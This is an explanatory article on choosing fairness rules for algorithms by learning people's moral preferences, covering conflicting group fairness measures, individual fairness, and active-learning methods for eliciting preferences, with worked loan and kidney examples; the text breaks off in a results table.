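# Learning people's moral preferences to set fairness rules for algorithms

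## Why fairness requires a choice, and what it means to learn that choice from people

Banks, courts and hospitals use algorithms to help decide who gets a loan, bail or a donated kidney. The field of algorithmic fairness studies when such algorithms treat people fairly and how to change them when they do not. Researchers have written many formulas to define fairness, but the same set of decisions is often fair under one formula and unfair under another, so someone has to choose between them. One way to choose is to learn from people's judgements. Researchers ask members of the public, experts or regulators to judge particular cases, fit a model to their answers, and use the model to set the rule that the algorithm must follow.

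### Ten loan applicants

In this example, a lender has ten applicants, five from group A and five from group B. An algorithm predicts who will repay, and the lender approves exactly those people. The table also shows who would actually repay, which no lender could know at the time.

| Group A | Would repay? | Approved? | Group B | Would repay? | Approved? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | yes | yes | B1 | yes | yes |
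| A2 | yes | yes | B2 | no | yes |
| A3 | yes | yes | B3 | no | no |
| A4 | yes | no | B4 | no | no |
| A5 | no | no | B5 | no | no |

Group fairness is the requirement that some rate, such as approvals or errors, be equal across social groups. Srivastava, Heidari and Krause (2019), in *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness*, showed people tests much like this table and gave formulas for several such rates. Three of them are enough to produce a disagreement:

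- Demographic parity compares the share of each group that the lender approves. That is 3 of 5 in group A (60%) and 2 of 5 in group B (40%), so group B comes off worse.
- Error parity compares the share of each group that the algorithm gets wrong. It makes one mistake in each group (A4 and B2), or 20% in both, so the groups are level.
- False negative parity looks only at people who would repay, and compares the share of them that the lender refuses. That is 1 of 4 in group A (25%) and none in group B, so group A comes off worse.

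A fairness intervention is a change to an algorithm's objective, constraints or outputs that aims to treat people more fairly. Any intervention on the decisions in this table improves one measure of fairness and worsens another. Approving A4 closes the false negative gap, but it leaves approval rates at 80% for group A and 40% for group B, with all the remaining errors in group B. Approving B3 instead equalizes approval rates at 60% but doubles group B's error rate to 40%. Even a perfect forecast would approve 80% of group A and 20% of group B.

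No set of decisions about these ten people satisfies all three measures. In any group, the approval rate minus the error rate equals p(1 − 2f), where p is the share of the group that would repay and f is its false negative rate. Wrongly approved applicants count once in each rate, so they cancel out. If the approval rate, error rate and f were each the same in both groups, then 0.8(1 − 2f) would have to equal 0.2(1 − 2f), which happens only when f is one half. The lender would have to refuse exactly half the repayers in each group, which is impossible in group B because it has only one repayer.

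### How general the conflict is

*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves that some fairness conditions conflict when groups differ in their base rates, meaning the share of people who have the outcome being predicted. For example, if two groups repay loans at different rates, an imperfect score cannot mean the same thing in both groups and also give both groups' repayers the same average score and both groups' defaulters the same average score. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026) states the conflict in terms of pairs of conditions. A useful but imperfect score can satisfy at most one of three conditions: equal scores across groups, equal scores across groups among people with the same outcome, and the same meaning for a score in each group.

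An identity from Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, shows where the trouble comes from. For any yes-or-no prediction,

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

In loan terms, FPR is the share of defaulters whom the lender approves, PPV is the share of approved people who repay, FNR (the false negative rate) is the share of repayers whom the lender rejects, and p (the base rate) is the share of all applicants who repay. For group B in the table, the formula gives 0.25 × 1 × 1 = 0.25, which matches the lender's approval of one of the group's four defaulters. If PPV is the same in both groups but p differs, FPR and FNR cannot both be equal across the groups.

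Chouldechova used the identity to explain a public dispute over COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to score how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to be labelled high-risk. The developer, Northpointe, replied that defendants labelled high-risk reoffended at about the same rate in both groups. Both sets of figures were correct. In the data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so a tool with equal PPV had to have unequal error rates.

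Researchers disagree about how much this matters in practice. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) cites experiments on 18 real datasets in which researchers allowed small gaps instead of requiring zero gaps, and found many models that came close on several conflicting measures at once. Kleinberg and colleagues had also proved an approximate version of their theorem, which states that a score can nearly satisfy all their conditions only where base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. The two findings are compatible because "nearly" can cover a wide range of gaps, but someone then has to decide how large a gap is tolerable. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) questions the assumption that base rates stay the same whatever the algorithm does, since people may change their behaviour in response to it.

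Adding more measures does not remove the need to choose either. Smola and Smola prove that, for any finite list of criteria, two groups can pass every one and still differ in a way that another criterion would catch. But *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) warns that reporting only one measure hides the trade-off that practitioners most need to see.

### Fairness between individuals

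Equal group rates can still be unfair to an individual. The lender could reach 60% approval in group B by approving B3, B4 and B5 and refusing B1, the only member who would repay. Examples like this led Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) to propose a different kind of rule in *Fairness Through Awareness*.

Individual fairness is the requirement that an algorithm treat people similarly when they are similar for the task at hand. In symbols, for every pair of people x and y,

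|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ d(x, y),

where f is a person's score, or chance of approval, and d is a similarity metric, a function that gives the distance between two people for the purposes of the decision. If A3 and A4 are 0.1 apart and A3 has a 90% chance of approval, then A4 must have at least 80%. A flat yes for A3 and a flat no for A4 would break the rule, which is why Dwork and colleagues let the decision involve chance. *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) relaxes the bound by a small constant. A lender could satisfy the rule trivially by giving everyone the same score, so Dwork and colleagues have the algorithm look for the decisions that cost the lender least among all those that respect the bound.

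Individual fairness also requires a choice, because someone has to set d, the metric for who counts as similar to whom. Dwork and colleagues wanted the metric to be public and open to revision, and imagined that a regulator might impose it or a civil rights organisation propose it. They thought obtaining one was among the hardest parts of their scheme. A lender might treat people as similar when they are equally likely to repay. Gillen, Jung and colleagues (2018), in *Online Learning with an Unknown Fairness Metric*, object that this ties fairness to what the lender is trying to predict, and leaves no room for someone who thinks, say, that college admissions should make up for past discrimination. *Towards Fair Predictions* (2026) likewise holds that people have to define similarity in context, because raw differences between attributes are inadequate.

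### What a moral preference is

A moral preference is a judgement about what someone ought to do when the choice affects other people. Applicant A4 may favour false negative parity because it would get A4 a loan, but that preference is self-interested. A bystander who thinks a lender owes the same chance to everyone who would repay has a moral preference.

Researchers try to elicit moral preferences through the wording of the question. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) described two patients and asked participants which one *should* get the only available kidney, rather than which one they would give it to. The participants had nothing to gain from either answer.

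Experiments provide evidence that such judgements are more than a preference for certain payoffs. *Mathematical foundations of moral preferences* (Capraro and Perc, 2021) reviews studies of the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other either accepts the split or rejects it, leaving both with nothing. People accept a split of 8 to 2 more often when the proposer's only alternative was 10 to 0 than when it was 5 to 5. The payoffs on offer are the same in both cases, so a theory based only on payoffs cannot explain the difference. Capraro and Perc attribute it to personal norms, which are people's own standards of right and wrong in a given situation.

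A moral preference is also more than an opinion about a single outcome. Someone who says A4 should have had the loan might care about everyone who was refused but would have repaid, or about group A, or about something in A4's file. To tell these apart, researchers need a model that covers cases the person has not seen. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) uses the standard model: a utility function u gives every option a score, and the person prefers x to x′ when u(x) > u(x′). Despite the word "utility", the model does not assume utilitarian ethics, since the score may depend on things like a patient's past misconduct. A good estimate of u predicts the person's verdicts on new dilemmas.

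A single answer is weak evidence of a person's moral preferences. Boerstler and colleagues imagine a doctor who prioritizes equity between hospitals one day and the number of patients treated the next, though nothing relevant has changed. Nobody could say which policy that doctor prefers, if either. Complaints about a system in use also need careful interpretation. According to *Bridging Formal and Perceived Fairness* (2026), people judge an algorithm by their own picture of how it works, which is often incomplete or wrong, so a system can pass a formal fairness test and still seem unfair to them.

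### Asking, fitting and asking again

Preference elicitation means asking a person questions to find out what they prefer. Preference learning means fitting a model that predicts a person's preferences from their answers or choices. Learning can happen without elicitation. *Data-driven preference learning methods for value-driven multiple criteria sorting with interacting criteria* (2019) contrasts automatic discovery from existing data with methods that need the decision maker to take part. For example, a bank could fit a model to its loan officers' past decisions without asking them anything. But what the officers did may not be what they think they should have done, which is a good reason to ask them when the preference is a moral one.

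Most studies that do ask run the same loop, which Keswani and colleagues write out as an algorithm:

1. Pose a query, usually a pairwise comparison, which shows two options and asks which is better.
2. Record the answer.
3. Refit the model to all the answers so far.
4. Choose the next query, and repeat until the questions run out.

Suppose a researcher wants to use the ten applicants to learn which of the three measures a person holds. The researcher shows the person the lender's original decisions and a version that also approves A4, and asks which discriminates more. Someone who believes in false negative parity will pick the original, which has a false negative gap of 25 points, while the altered version has none. Someone who believes in demographic parity or error parity will pick the altered version, which raises the approval gap from 20 to 40 points and the error gap from zero to 20.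 If the person picks the altered version, a sensible next query compares the original with a version that also approves B3. That change removes the approval gap and opens an error gap, so the two remaining measures give different answers. If the person had picked the original in the first query, the B3 query would have been useless, because both versions have the same false negative gap.

Choosing queries this way, based on earlier answers, is called active learning. Because real answers are noisy, researchers shift probability between hypotheses instead of ruling them out. They often use the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance of choosing an option rises with its lead in score. Unlike the loan example, each test by Srivastava and colleagues compared two algorithms with the same overall accuracy, so that nobody could answer just by picking the less accurate one.

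### Two meanings of "online"

Papers on this subject often call their methods "online", meaning that data arrive one step at a time and each step may depend on earlier ones. Keswani and colleagues use the word for the loop above, in which a person answers hypothetical questions in sequence.

Gillen and colleagues study learning that happens while an algorithm makes real decisions. In each round, a lender's algorithm receives a batch of applicants, gives each a probability of approval and picks one. It then sees how that loan turned out. A regulator who "knows unfairness when he sees it" looks at the probabilities and names the pairs of applicants whom the algorithm treated too differently, but doesn't say by how much or ever state a metric. The algorithm has to learn what the regulator considers fair while also learning who will repay. Researchers judge it partly by its regret, which is its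 total shortfall against the best fixed fair rule in hindsight. Mistakes are much more serious here than when an algorithm learns by asking volunteers questions, because a bad decision can deny a real applicant a loan, while a bad question wastes a minute of a volunteer's time.

In either setting, people's preferences may change as the sequence runs. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, gave more than 400 people the same kidney dilemmas over several sessions, and participants changed their answers 6–20% of the time on average. Some of that may be fatigue and some real reconsideration. A person can also hold steady principles that give different answers as the facts change. Chen, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *Local Justice and Machine Learning*, describe the staff of a storm-damaged New Orleans hospital who could not evacuate everyone. Over several days,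 the staff moved from putting the most vulnerable patients first to trying to do the most good overall. A model that assumes one fixed ranking will misrepresent the preferences of people like these.

### Four things to elicit

Studies also differ in what they ask people to judge.

| What the researchers want | What the person looks at | What the person answers |
|---|---|---|
| A fairness measure | Two algorithms' predictions for the same people | Which algorithm discriminates more |
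| A similarity metric | Two individuals | How alike they are for this decision |
| A verdict on a decision | What an algorithm did with actual applicants | Which treatment was unfair |
| A ranking of policy outcomes | The projected results of two policies | Which policy is morally more acceptable |

Asking people for a fairness measure gives the most compact result, a formula that an engineer can apply at once, but it assumes that one of the listed formulas accurately describes what people think. Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge making this assumption. A similarity metric assumes less about the form of the answer but needs far more data because it covers every possible pair of people. No sample of pairs can guarantee the bound for all the others, as noted in *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness*.

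Verdicts require the least from people. In *Monotone Individual Fairness* (2024), panels of auditors, such as financial experts and ethicists, only have to report which decisions they find unfair, not how unfair those decisions are.

People can also be asked to rank the outcomes of whole policies instead of judging individual cases. Chen and colleagues described an epidemic with too few doses of a cure and gave participants two phased plans for distributing them. For each plan, participants saw how many people in groups such as the elderly, caregivers and essential workers would be cured, die or remain at risk. They could therefore consider what a policy had already done for a group before deciding who should come next, which they couldn't do when comparing two patients.

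## Learning a preference from a sequence of questions

To learn a moral preference from pairwise comparisons, researchers need a model that links the features of two options to the chance that a person picks each one. They also need a rule for deciding what to ask next. Keswani and colleagues illustrate the task with this question from the kidney study by Boerstler and colleagues:

| | Patient A | Patient B |
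|---|---|---|
| Weekly work hours | 10 | 30 |
| Life years gained | 25 | 25 |
| Elderly dependents | 3 | 0 |
| Years waiting | 5 | 1 |

Someone who thinks dependents or waiting time should count will lean towards A, while someone who thinks work should count will lean towards B.

### Scores and choice probabilities

The usual model starts with a linear utility, which is a score equal to the weighted sum of an option's features:

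u(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d,

where x₁ to x_d are the features and each w is the weight a person gives to one of them. Suppose a person's weights are 0.02 for each weekly work hour, 0.3 for each elderly dependent and 0.1 for each year of waiting (these numbers are invented). Life years add the same amount to both scores, so they can be left out. A then scores 0.2 + 0.9 + 0.5 = 1.6 and B scores 0.6 + 0 + 0.1 = 0.7, which puts A ahead by 0.9.

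The weights also show how the person trades one feature against another. Here, one dependent matters as much as three years of waiting or 15 hours of work a week. The model assumes that these rates are constant, so a third dependent counts as much as the first, regardless of the patient's other features.

If people always chose the higher score, this person would pick A every time. The Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, instead turns the difference between the two scores into a probability:

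P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(u(A) − u(B))).

A lead of 0.9 gives A about a 71% chance of being chosen. A lead of zero gives 50%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Under this model, people's answers are therefore most inconsistent when the lead is small.

The overall size of the weights measures how consistent a person's choices are. Doubling all three weights would leave every trade-off and ranking unchanged, but it would double A's lead to 1.8 and raise the chance of choosing A to 86%.

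### Fitting the weights

Researchers see only the answers, so they have to infer the weights. The standard tool is logistic regression, which predicts a yes-or-no outcome from a weighted sum. Each question becomes a list of differences between the two patients. Subtracting B's values from A's gives −20 work hours, 3 dependents and 4 years of waiting. The outcome y is 1 if the person chose A and 0 if they chose B. Researchers then look for the weights that make the whole set of answers most probable.

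It usually starts from a guess and improves it in small steps. For each answer, the computer finds the probability p that the current weights give to A, then moves the weights in proportion to

(y − p) × (features of A − features of B).

If p is 0.71 and the person picks A, the multiplier is 0.29. The weights on dependents and waiting go up a little and the weight on work goes down. If the person picks B, the multiplier is −0.71, so the weights move further in the opposite direction. Unexpected answers change the weights most. The fit is finished when the changes from all the answers add up to zero.

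Some sets of answers have no best-fitting weights. When one set of weights can reproduce every answer, doubling those weights makes the answers more probable under the model, and so does doubling them again. Researchers keep the weights from growing without limit by adding a penalty for large ones.

A harder problem is that a single answer doesn't show why the person gave it. A vote for patient A raises the weights on both dependents and waiting time, even if the person never looked at the waiting time. The fit can separate the two only after the person answers other questions, such as one in which the patient with more dependents has waited less. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) studied a severe case of this problem in *From Weights to Words*. They asked 450 people to make 20 choices each between actions in everyday moral dilemmas. Their computer model described each action with 4,096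 numbers, far too many to weight reliably from 20 answers. They therefore had a language model propose ten dimensions people might care about, such as privacy and social harmony, and fitted only ten weights per person. This predicted held-out choices 8.1 percentage points more accurately than using ten random combinations of the original numbers. When participants could also reject reasons that the model had wrongly inferred from their choices, accuracy rose by a further 4.5 points.

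### One weight and seven questions

Choosing better questions is another way to learn more from a few answers. According to the course slides for Stanford's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences*, this could cut the cost of collecting comparisons by 80%. A case with one unknown weight shows where such savings come from.

Suppose a person scores patients by

w × dependents + (1 − w) × waiting time,

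with both features rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The trade-off weight w is somewhere between 0 and 1. Patient C leads by an amount a on dependents, and patient D leads by an amount b on waiting time. The person prefers C when w × a is larger than (1 − w) × b, which means when w is above b/(a + b). By choosing a and b, the researcher can put that threshold anywhere. Equal leads put it at 0.5, and a waiting-time lead three times as large puts it at 0.75.

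The most efficient plan is to place each threshold in the middle of the range that remains. If the true weight is 0.7 and the person makes no mistakes, the answers run as follows:

| Question | Threshold | Answer | Remaining range for w |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | C | 0.5 to 1 |
| 2 | 0.75 | D | 0.5 to 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.625 | C | 0.625 to 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.6875 | C | 0.6875 to 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.7188 | D | 0.6875 to 0.7188 |
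| 6 | 0.7031 | D | 0.6875 to 0.7031 |
| 7 | 0.6953 | C | 0.6953 to 0.7031 |

Each answer halves the range, so seven answers reduce it to 1/128, or less than 0.01. Seven questions with random thresholds would leave a range about 0.24 wide on average, and getting it below 0.01 would take about 200 such questions.

This efficiency depends on every answer being right. Suppose the person mistakenly picks D on the first question. The range becomes 0 to 0.5, which excludes the true weight. Every later threshold is below 0.5, so the person truthfully answers C six times, and the procedure ends with a range of 0.492 to 0.5. The result looks as precise as before but is wrong, and more questions of the same kind will never correct it. Random questions would have kept testing weights above 0.5 and exposed the contradiction.

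Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Construction*, raise this objection to methods that treat each answer as a hard constraint. They recommend the Bayesian approach of shifting probability between the possible weights instead of ruling any out. Suppose the learner in the example assumes that any answer has a 10% chance of being a mistake. After the slip, it still gives a 10% probability to weights above 0.5. If it then places each threshold so that half the probability lies on either side, three truthful answers raise that figure to 18%, then 32%, then 58%, so the learner has recovered from the error by the fourth question.

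### Asking near the decision boundary

With several weights, researchers can no longer halve a range by picking a midpoint. Keswani and colleagues test two ways of extending the idea. One of them looks for questions that the current model finds hardest to predict. It works like this:

1. Fit a support vector machine to the answers so far. This is a standard classifier, and here it looks for the weights that separate the two kinds of answer by the widest margin.
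2. Generate 1,000 random pairs of patients.
3. Use the fitted weights to calculate the gap between the two scores in each pair.
4. Ask about the pair with the smallest gap, ignoring its sign, then refit.

A pair with no gap is on the decision boundary, where the predicted choice flips from one patient to the other. With the invented kidney weights, the gap between patients A and B is 0.9, so comparing them would make a poor question. A better question would compare a patient with one who works 10 more hours and has waited a year longer but has one fewer dependent. The gap is then 0.2 + 0.1 − 0.3 = 0.

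Each answer rules out some combinations of weights. Computer scientists call the combinations that still fit all the answers the version space. A question near the boundary tends to cut that space roughly in half, as the midpoint did with one weight. As with the midpoint, a wrong answer can remove the half that contains the right weights.

The Bradley-Terry model gives a similar reason for asking close questions. The Stanford slides show that the information in an answer is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the chance of choosing the first option. That product is 0.25 for an even choice, 0.21 for the original kidney pair and 0.05 for a choice the model predicts with 95% confidence. But information also grows with the differences between the patients. A choice between two identical patients would be even, but the answer would give the researcher no information. Selecting pairs only for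 their small score gaps can therefore lead to questions about patients so alike that the answer is mostly noise.

### Asking where the hypotheses disagree

The other method, Bayesian active learning by disagreement, takes account of why a prediction is uncertain. Neil Houlsby and colleagues introduced it in 2011. Instead of one set of weights, the learner keeps a probability distribution over many sets, and each set is a hypothesis about what the person cares about. Keswani and colleagues' version goes through these steps:

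1. Use the answers so far to update the distribution over weights.
2. Generate 1,000 random pairs of patients.
3. For each pair, measure how uncertain the answer is when the learner averages over all the hypotheses.
4. Subtract the uncertainty that would remain, on average, if the learner knew which hypothesis was true.
5. Ask about the pair with the largest result, then repeat.

In symbols, the learner picks the question that maximizes

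H(answer | answers so far) − average over w of H(answer | w).

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that equals 1 bit for a fair coin flip and 0 for a certain outcome. The first term is high when the learner cannot predict the answer. The second is low when the person would find the question easy, whatever their weights are.

For example, suppose a learner has two equally likely hypotheses, that a person cares only about dependents or only about waiting time. The learner could ask the person to choose between a patient with more dependents and a patient who has waited longer. The person would choose the patient with more dependents with 95% probability under the first hypothesis and 5% under the second. Averaged over both hypotheses, the two answers are equally likely, so the uncertainty about the answer is 1 bit. Knowing which hypothesis is true would reduce that uncertainty to 0.29 bits,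 so the question provides an expected 0.71 bits of information about the person's preference.

Another question compares two patients who differ only in their work hours. Both hypotheses predict a 50% chance of choosing either patient, because neither gives work hours any weight. The overall uncertainty is again 1 bit, but all of it would remain even if the learner knew which hypothesis was true, so the answer can't help the learner tell them apart. A rule based only on how close the overall prediction is to 50% would rate the two questions equally.

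Srivastava and colleagues used a related method, EC2, to choose from a short list of fairness measures. Like most such methods, learning by disagreement looks only one question ahead. Wang and colleagues instead use a search technique from game-playing programs to explore whole sequences of questions and answers. In tests with computer-generated answers, this technique reduced uncertainty faster than one-step rules.

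### The simulated respondents

Keswani and colleagues tested, only in simulation, whether either method beats random questions when moral preferences are unstable, complicated or noisy. Each respondent was a program whose weights the researchers had set, so they could compare the learned weights with the true ones, which is impossible with human participants. The results show what would happen if people behaved as the programs did.

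In the basic set-up, the researchers drew each weight at random between −1 and 1. Cases had between 3 and 15 features, each with a value from 1 to 10, and respondents answered between 5 and 50 comparisons. The researchers tested the boundary and disagreement methods of choosing questions against a baseline that picked pairs at random. All three used the same support vector machine to learn the final weights, so any difference in their results came from the questions. The researchers measured how often the learned weights predicted the respondent's choices in 1,000 new comparisons, and averaged the results over 50 respondents in each condition. The distance between the learned and true weights showed similar trends.

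When preferences were stable, linear and free of noise, both active methods beat random questions in every case.

### When preferences change partway through

In the first set of harder tests, each respondent changed weights once, at question 10, 20 or 30. Some simplified their preferences to save effort, some started considering more features, and some adopted unrelated weights, as a person might after a change of moral outlook. Both active methods were ahead of random questions before the change. What happened afterwards depended on the number of features:

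| What the respondent does | With 5 features | With 10 features |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps only the most heavily weighted feature | After a change at question 10, the disagreement method overtakes random questions within 10 more | After a change at question 20 or 30, both active methods do no better than random questions, and sometimes worse, for the rest of the run |
| Keeps only one feature, chosen at random | The disagreement method recovers well from an early change | Recovery is much slower |
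| Switches to unrelated weights | The disagreement method overtakes random questions within 20 more | Both active methods do no better than random questions, and sometimes worse |

The trends were similar for respondents who switched from using one feature to all of them. The boundary method generally recovered more slowly than the disagreement method.

When the change in preference was smaller, with respondents keeping their four most important features instead of one, both active methods recovered well and stayed ahead of random questions. Accuracy fell further when respondents kept one randomly chosen feature than when they kept their most important one, because their old answers then predicted the new preference less well.

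Old answers harm all three procedures because the final fit includes them. They harm active learning more because it also uses them to choose the next question. A respondent who has stopped caring about everything except waiting time may keep getting questions about fine trade-offs between work and dependents. Keswani and colleagues expect active learning to recover eventually, but in the hardest cases only after more than 50 questions, and researchers use active learning because they cannot ask that many.

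### When the model has the wrong form

A person with stable preferences may still not decide by adding up weighted features. Keswani and colleagues cite the philosopher Shelly Kagan, who argued that the importance of one moral consideration can depend on which others are present. They simulated respondents whose choices departed from the linear model in three ways, while the learning algorithm still used that model.

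Some respondents used a short decision tree, a series of if-then rules. A person might favour patients older than 50 but ignore their exact age. With many features, the disagreement method was slightly more accurate than random questions after 30 comparisons. With few features, both active methods were about as accurate as random questions or less accurate.

Other respondents let features interact, for example by giving dependents more weight when the patient was young. Accuracy fell as the number of interactions rose. Both active methods could still beat random questions after 30 comparisons when there were far fewer interactions than features.

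A third group used information the learner did not have. When more features were missing, accuracy was lower and the gap between active and random questions was smaller.

Active learning can, at best, find the linear model that comes closest to the person's real preferences. If that model is a poor fit, finding it sooner has little value. The answers may also be hard to reuse. The algorithm picked the questions to suit a linear model, so they may cover the wrong cases for a researcher who later wants to fit a decision tree.

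A learning algorithm can also use the wrong model of how people turn their preferences into answers. In *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, Flanigan and Si (2026) simulated respondents who had linear preferences over five features but departed from the Bradley-Terry model when they felt torn or indifferent. Then some flipped a coin, some went by the most important feature that settled the choice, and some favoured whichever patient was more like themselves. The algorithm selected questions by disagreement and used the Bradley-Terry model throughout.

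The errors in the learned weights were between 14% and 24% of the largest possible error, but the resulting rule still usually picked a good candidate from five. Its average loss, as a share of the typical difference in score between the best and worst candidates, was 0.5% for the coin-flippers, 1.1% for those who relied on one feature and 2.6% for those who favoured people like themselves. In the worst cases, these groups' losses were 21%, 17% and 39% of the largest possible difference. Weights learned this way might be good enough for routine decisions, but they would be poor evidence of how much the person values each feature, and they could fail badly on an unusual patient. Flanigan and Si used active learning in every condition, so their results do not show whether random questions would have avoided these errors.

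### Two kinds of noise

Keswani and colleagues also separated two sources of inconsistency. With response noise, a respondent works out both scores correctly but then adds a random error to the difference between them, which mostly changes the answer when the scores are close. With preference noise, the respondent draws new weights, centred on their usual ones, before each question. They might care a lot about dependents in one question and much less in the next.

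The researchers varied the amount of noise, σ, in both models. With response noise, the disagreement method stayed more accurate than random questions even at high values of σ. At σ = 2, it became more accurate after as few as 20 comparisons. The boundary method did better than random questions when σ was small, but it lost its advantage as σ grew. One likely reason is that it selects the questions with the smallest score gaps, where this kind of noise does the most harm.

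At almost every level of preference noise above zero, neither active method did noticeably better than random questions. All three procedures learned the underlying weights poorly once σ was above 1.

However, the values of σ in the two models are not directly comparable. In the response model, σ is the typical error in the score gap. In the preference model, the errors are in the weights, which are multiplied by differences of several points between patients. If features are spread evenly from 1 to 10, preference noise with σ = 1 produces a typical error of about 4 in the score gap, twice as much as response noise with σ = 2. With five features, this preference noise would reverse about one in five answers to random questions, while the response noise would reverse about one in eight. Part of the contrast between the two results may therefore come from different amounts of noise.

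With response noise, a researcher can get clearer answers by making the two patients more different, because the score gap grows while the error stays the same size. The error grows along with the gap under preference noise, so an algorithm has less to gain from choosing its questions carefully.

In a further test, both kinds of noise decreased as the respondent gained experience. σ was divided by the square root of the number of questions, so by question 25 it was a fifth of its starting value. Active learning's advantage was then much larger under response noise. Under preference noise, active learning still helped only when the noise started small.

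### When active learning still helps

In these simulations, active learning did better than random questions when a few features described each case, a linear score roughly matched how people judge, and most inconsistent answers were slips on close cases. If people are still working out what they think, the better method depends on how soon their views settle and how much they change. With large modelling errors, the two methods usually performed about equally. Active learning did clearly worse when cases had many features and respondents changed their minds late.

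Keswani and colleagues suggest several remedies. Researchers could ignore the first few answers or give recent ones more weight. They could let the model include interactions and use a penalty to remove unnecessary ones. They could also replace the support vector machine with a broader mix of linear and tree-based models, though choosing good questions for such a mix is difficult. Most of these changes require researchers to know beforehand which problem they face. Including some random questions in every survey is a modest precaution that gives a fair test of the model's predictions whichever problem occurs.

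Whether active questions work better than random ones also depends on the method of tracking uncertainty. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) compared the two using five such methods. Active questions did significantly better with three methods but had no advantage with the other two, including the one the paper proposed.

*Deploying a Robust Active Preference Elicitation Algorithm* (2023) describes an experiment with 193 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. The workers answered two sets of questions comparing policies for deciding which COVID-19 patients should get scarce hospital resources. An active method that guards against the worst case among the preferences still possible chose one set, and the other was random. Of the 155 people who strictly preferred one of the resulting recommendations,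 94 chose the active method's policy and 61 chose the one based on random questions. This is encouraging evidence on a moral question, but a person can like a recommended policy even if the model behind it predicts their other judgements badly.

The experiment by Wojtowicz and colleagues had more participants, but it did not adapt the questions to earlier answers, a step the researchers leave to future work. Keswani and colleagues call for studies in which people answer both actively chosen and random comparisons, to see whether the problems seen in simulations appear in practice.

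Active learning may also help more with some people's preferences than with others'. *Adaptive Elicitation of Latent Information Using Natural Language* (2025) tested adaptive questions on several datasets, including OpinionQA, a collection of answers to public opinion surveys. The algorithm chose a few questions, saw a person's answers to them, and predicted the rest. On OpinionQA, the improvement over random questions was five times as large for answers that fewer than 30% of people gave as for answers in general. On two other datasets, it was more than ten times as large. An average respondent is easy to predict from what most people think, so good questions matter most for someone with unusual views. If the same holds for moral preferences, a survey that relies on a few random questions will tend to be least accurate for people with uncommon views.

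## Which group fairness measure people choose

Srivastava and colleagues used active learning to find out which group fairness measure best matches people's judgements. They recruited 100 people on Mechanical Turk for a scenario about predicting crime and another 100 for one about predicting skin cancer. Before starting, they registered their predictions that most answers about crime would fit equal false negative or false positive rates, that most answers about cancer would fit equal accuracy, and that people would give more weight to accuracy when the stakes were high. The first two predictions were wrong.

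### Ten people and two algorithms

Each test showed ten hypothetical people, colour-coded by race and gender, with the true outcome for each person and the predictions of two algorithms. The participant picked the algorithm they considered more discriminatory and gave a reason. Each participant answered at most 20 tests.

The researchers compared the answers with four measures. Three were demographic parity, error parity and false negative parity, as in the loan example. The fourth, false discovery parity, compares the share of an algorithm's positive labels that are wrong in each group. In the crime scenario, this is the share of people labelled as future offenders who would not have offended.

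### How EC2 chooses the next test

There were 9,262 possible tests, and the researchers used EC2 to choose between them. The name stands for "equivalence class edge cutting". In principle, it works like this:

1. Consider every possible set of answers to all 9,262 tests.
2. Sort these sets into four classes, one per fairness measure, by finding the measure that makes each set most probable.
3. Draw a link, or edge, between every two sets that are in different classes.
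4. Ask the question whose answer will, on average, cut the most edges by ruling out sets of answers.
5. Repeat until no edges remain or the questions run out.

No computer could list that many sets of answers, so the researchers used a fast approximation. It gives each test t the score

score(t) = Σₒ P(o) Σᵢ P(hᵢ | o)² − Σᵢ P(hᵢ)²,

where h₁ to h₄ are the four measures, o is one of the two possible answers, and all the probabilities take earlier answers into account. The sum of squares is 0.25 when the four measures are equally likely and 1 when one of them is certain. The test with the highest score therefore does the most, on average, to concentrate the probability on a few measures.

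To update those probabilities, EC2 needs to know how likely each answer is under each measure. Srivastava and colleagues calculated how unequal the groups' rates were under each algorithm, using

E = (1/2n) Σ [(b/μ)² − 1],

where b is a group's rate, μ is the average rate across groups and n is the number of groups. As in the Bradley-Terry model, the chance of calling an algorithm more discriminatory rises with its lead in E.

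Suppose a second algorithm for the ten loan applicants approves A4 and A5 as well as everyone the lender originally approved. Both algorithms make two mistakes, so they are equally accurate. The table gives the rates for group A and then group B.

| Measure | Original algorithm | Second algorithm | Chance of calling the second more discriminatory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | 60%, 40% | 100%, 40% | 52% |
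| Error parity | 20%, 20% | 20%, 20% | 50% |
| False discovery parity | 0%, 50% | 20%, 50% | 40% |
| False negative parity | 25%, 0% | 0%, 0% | 38% |

If a person picks the second algorithm, the probability that they follow demographic parity rises from 25% to 29%, and the probability that they follow false negative parity falls to 21%. One answer changes the probabilities only slightly, so EC2 needs a series of them. In simulations where respondents followed a known measure, random tests took at least 600 questions to identify it with high probability, while EC2 took about 20. The simulated respondents answered exactly as the model assumed, which real people may not do.

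The formula for E also measures inequality in a debatable way, by comparing ratios rather than gaps. Rates of 25% and 0% count as far more unequal than rates of 100% and 40%. Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that they could have chosen many other response models.

### Most people matched demographic parity

EC2 counted a participant as matching a measure when its final probability was above 80%.

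| Matching measure | Crime | Skin cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | 80% | 73% |
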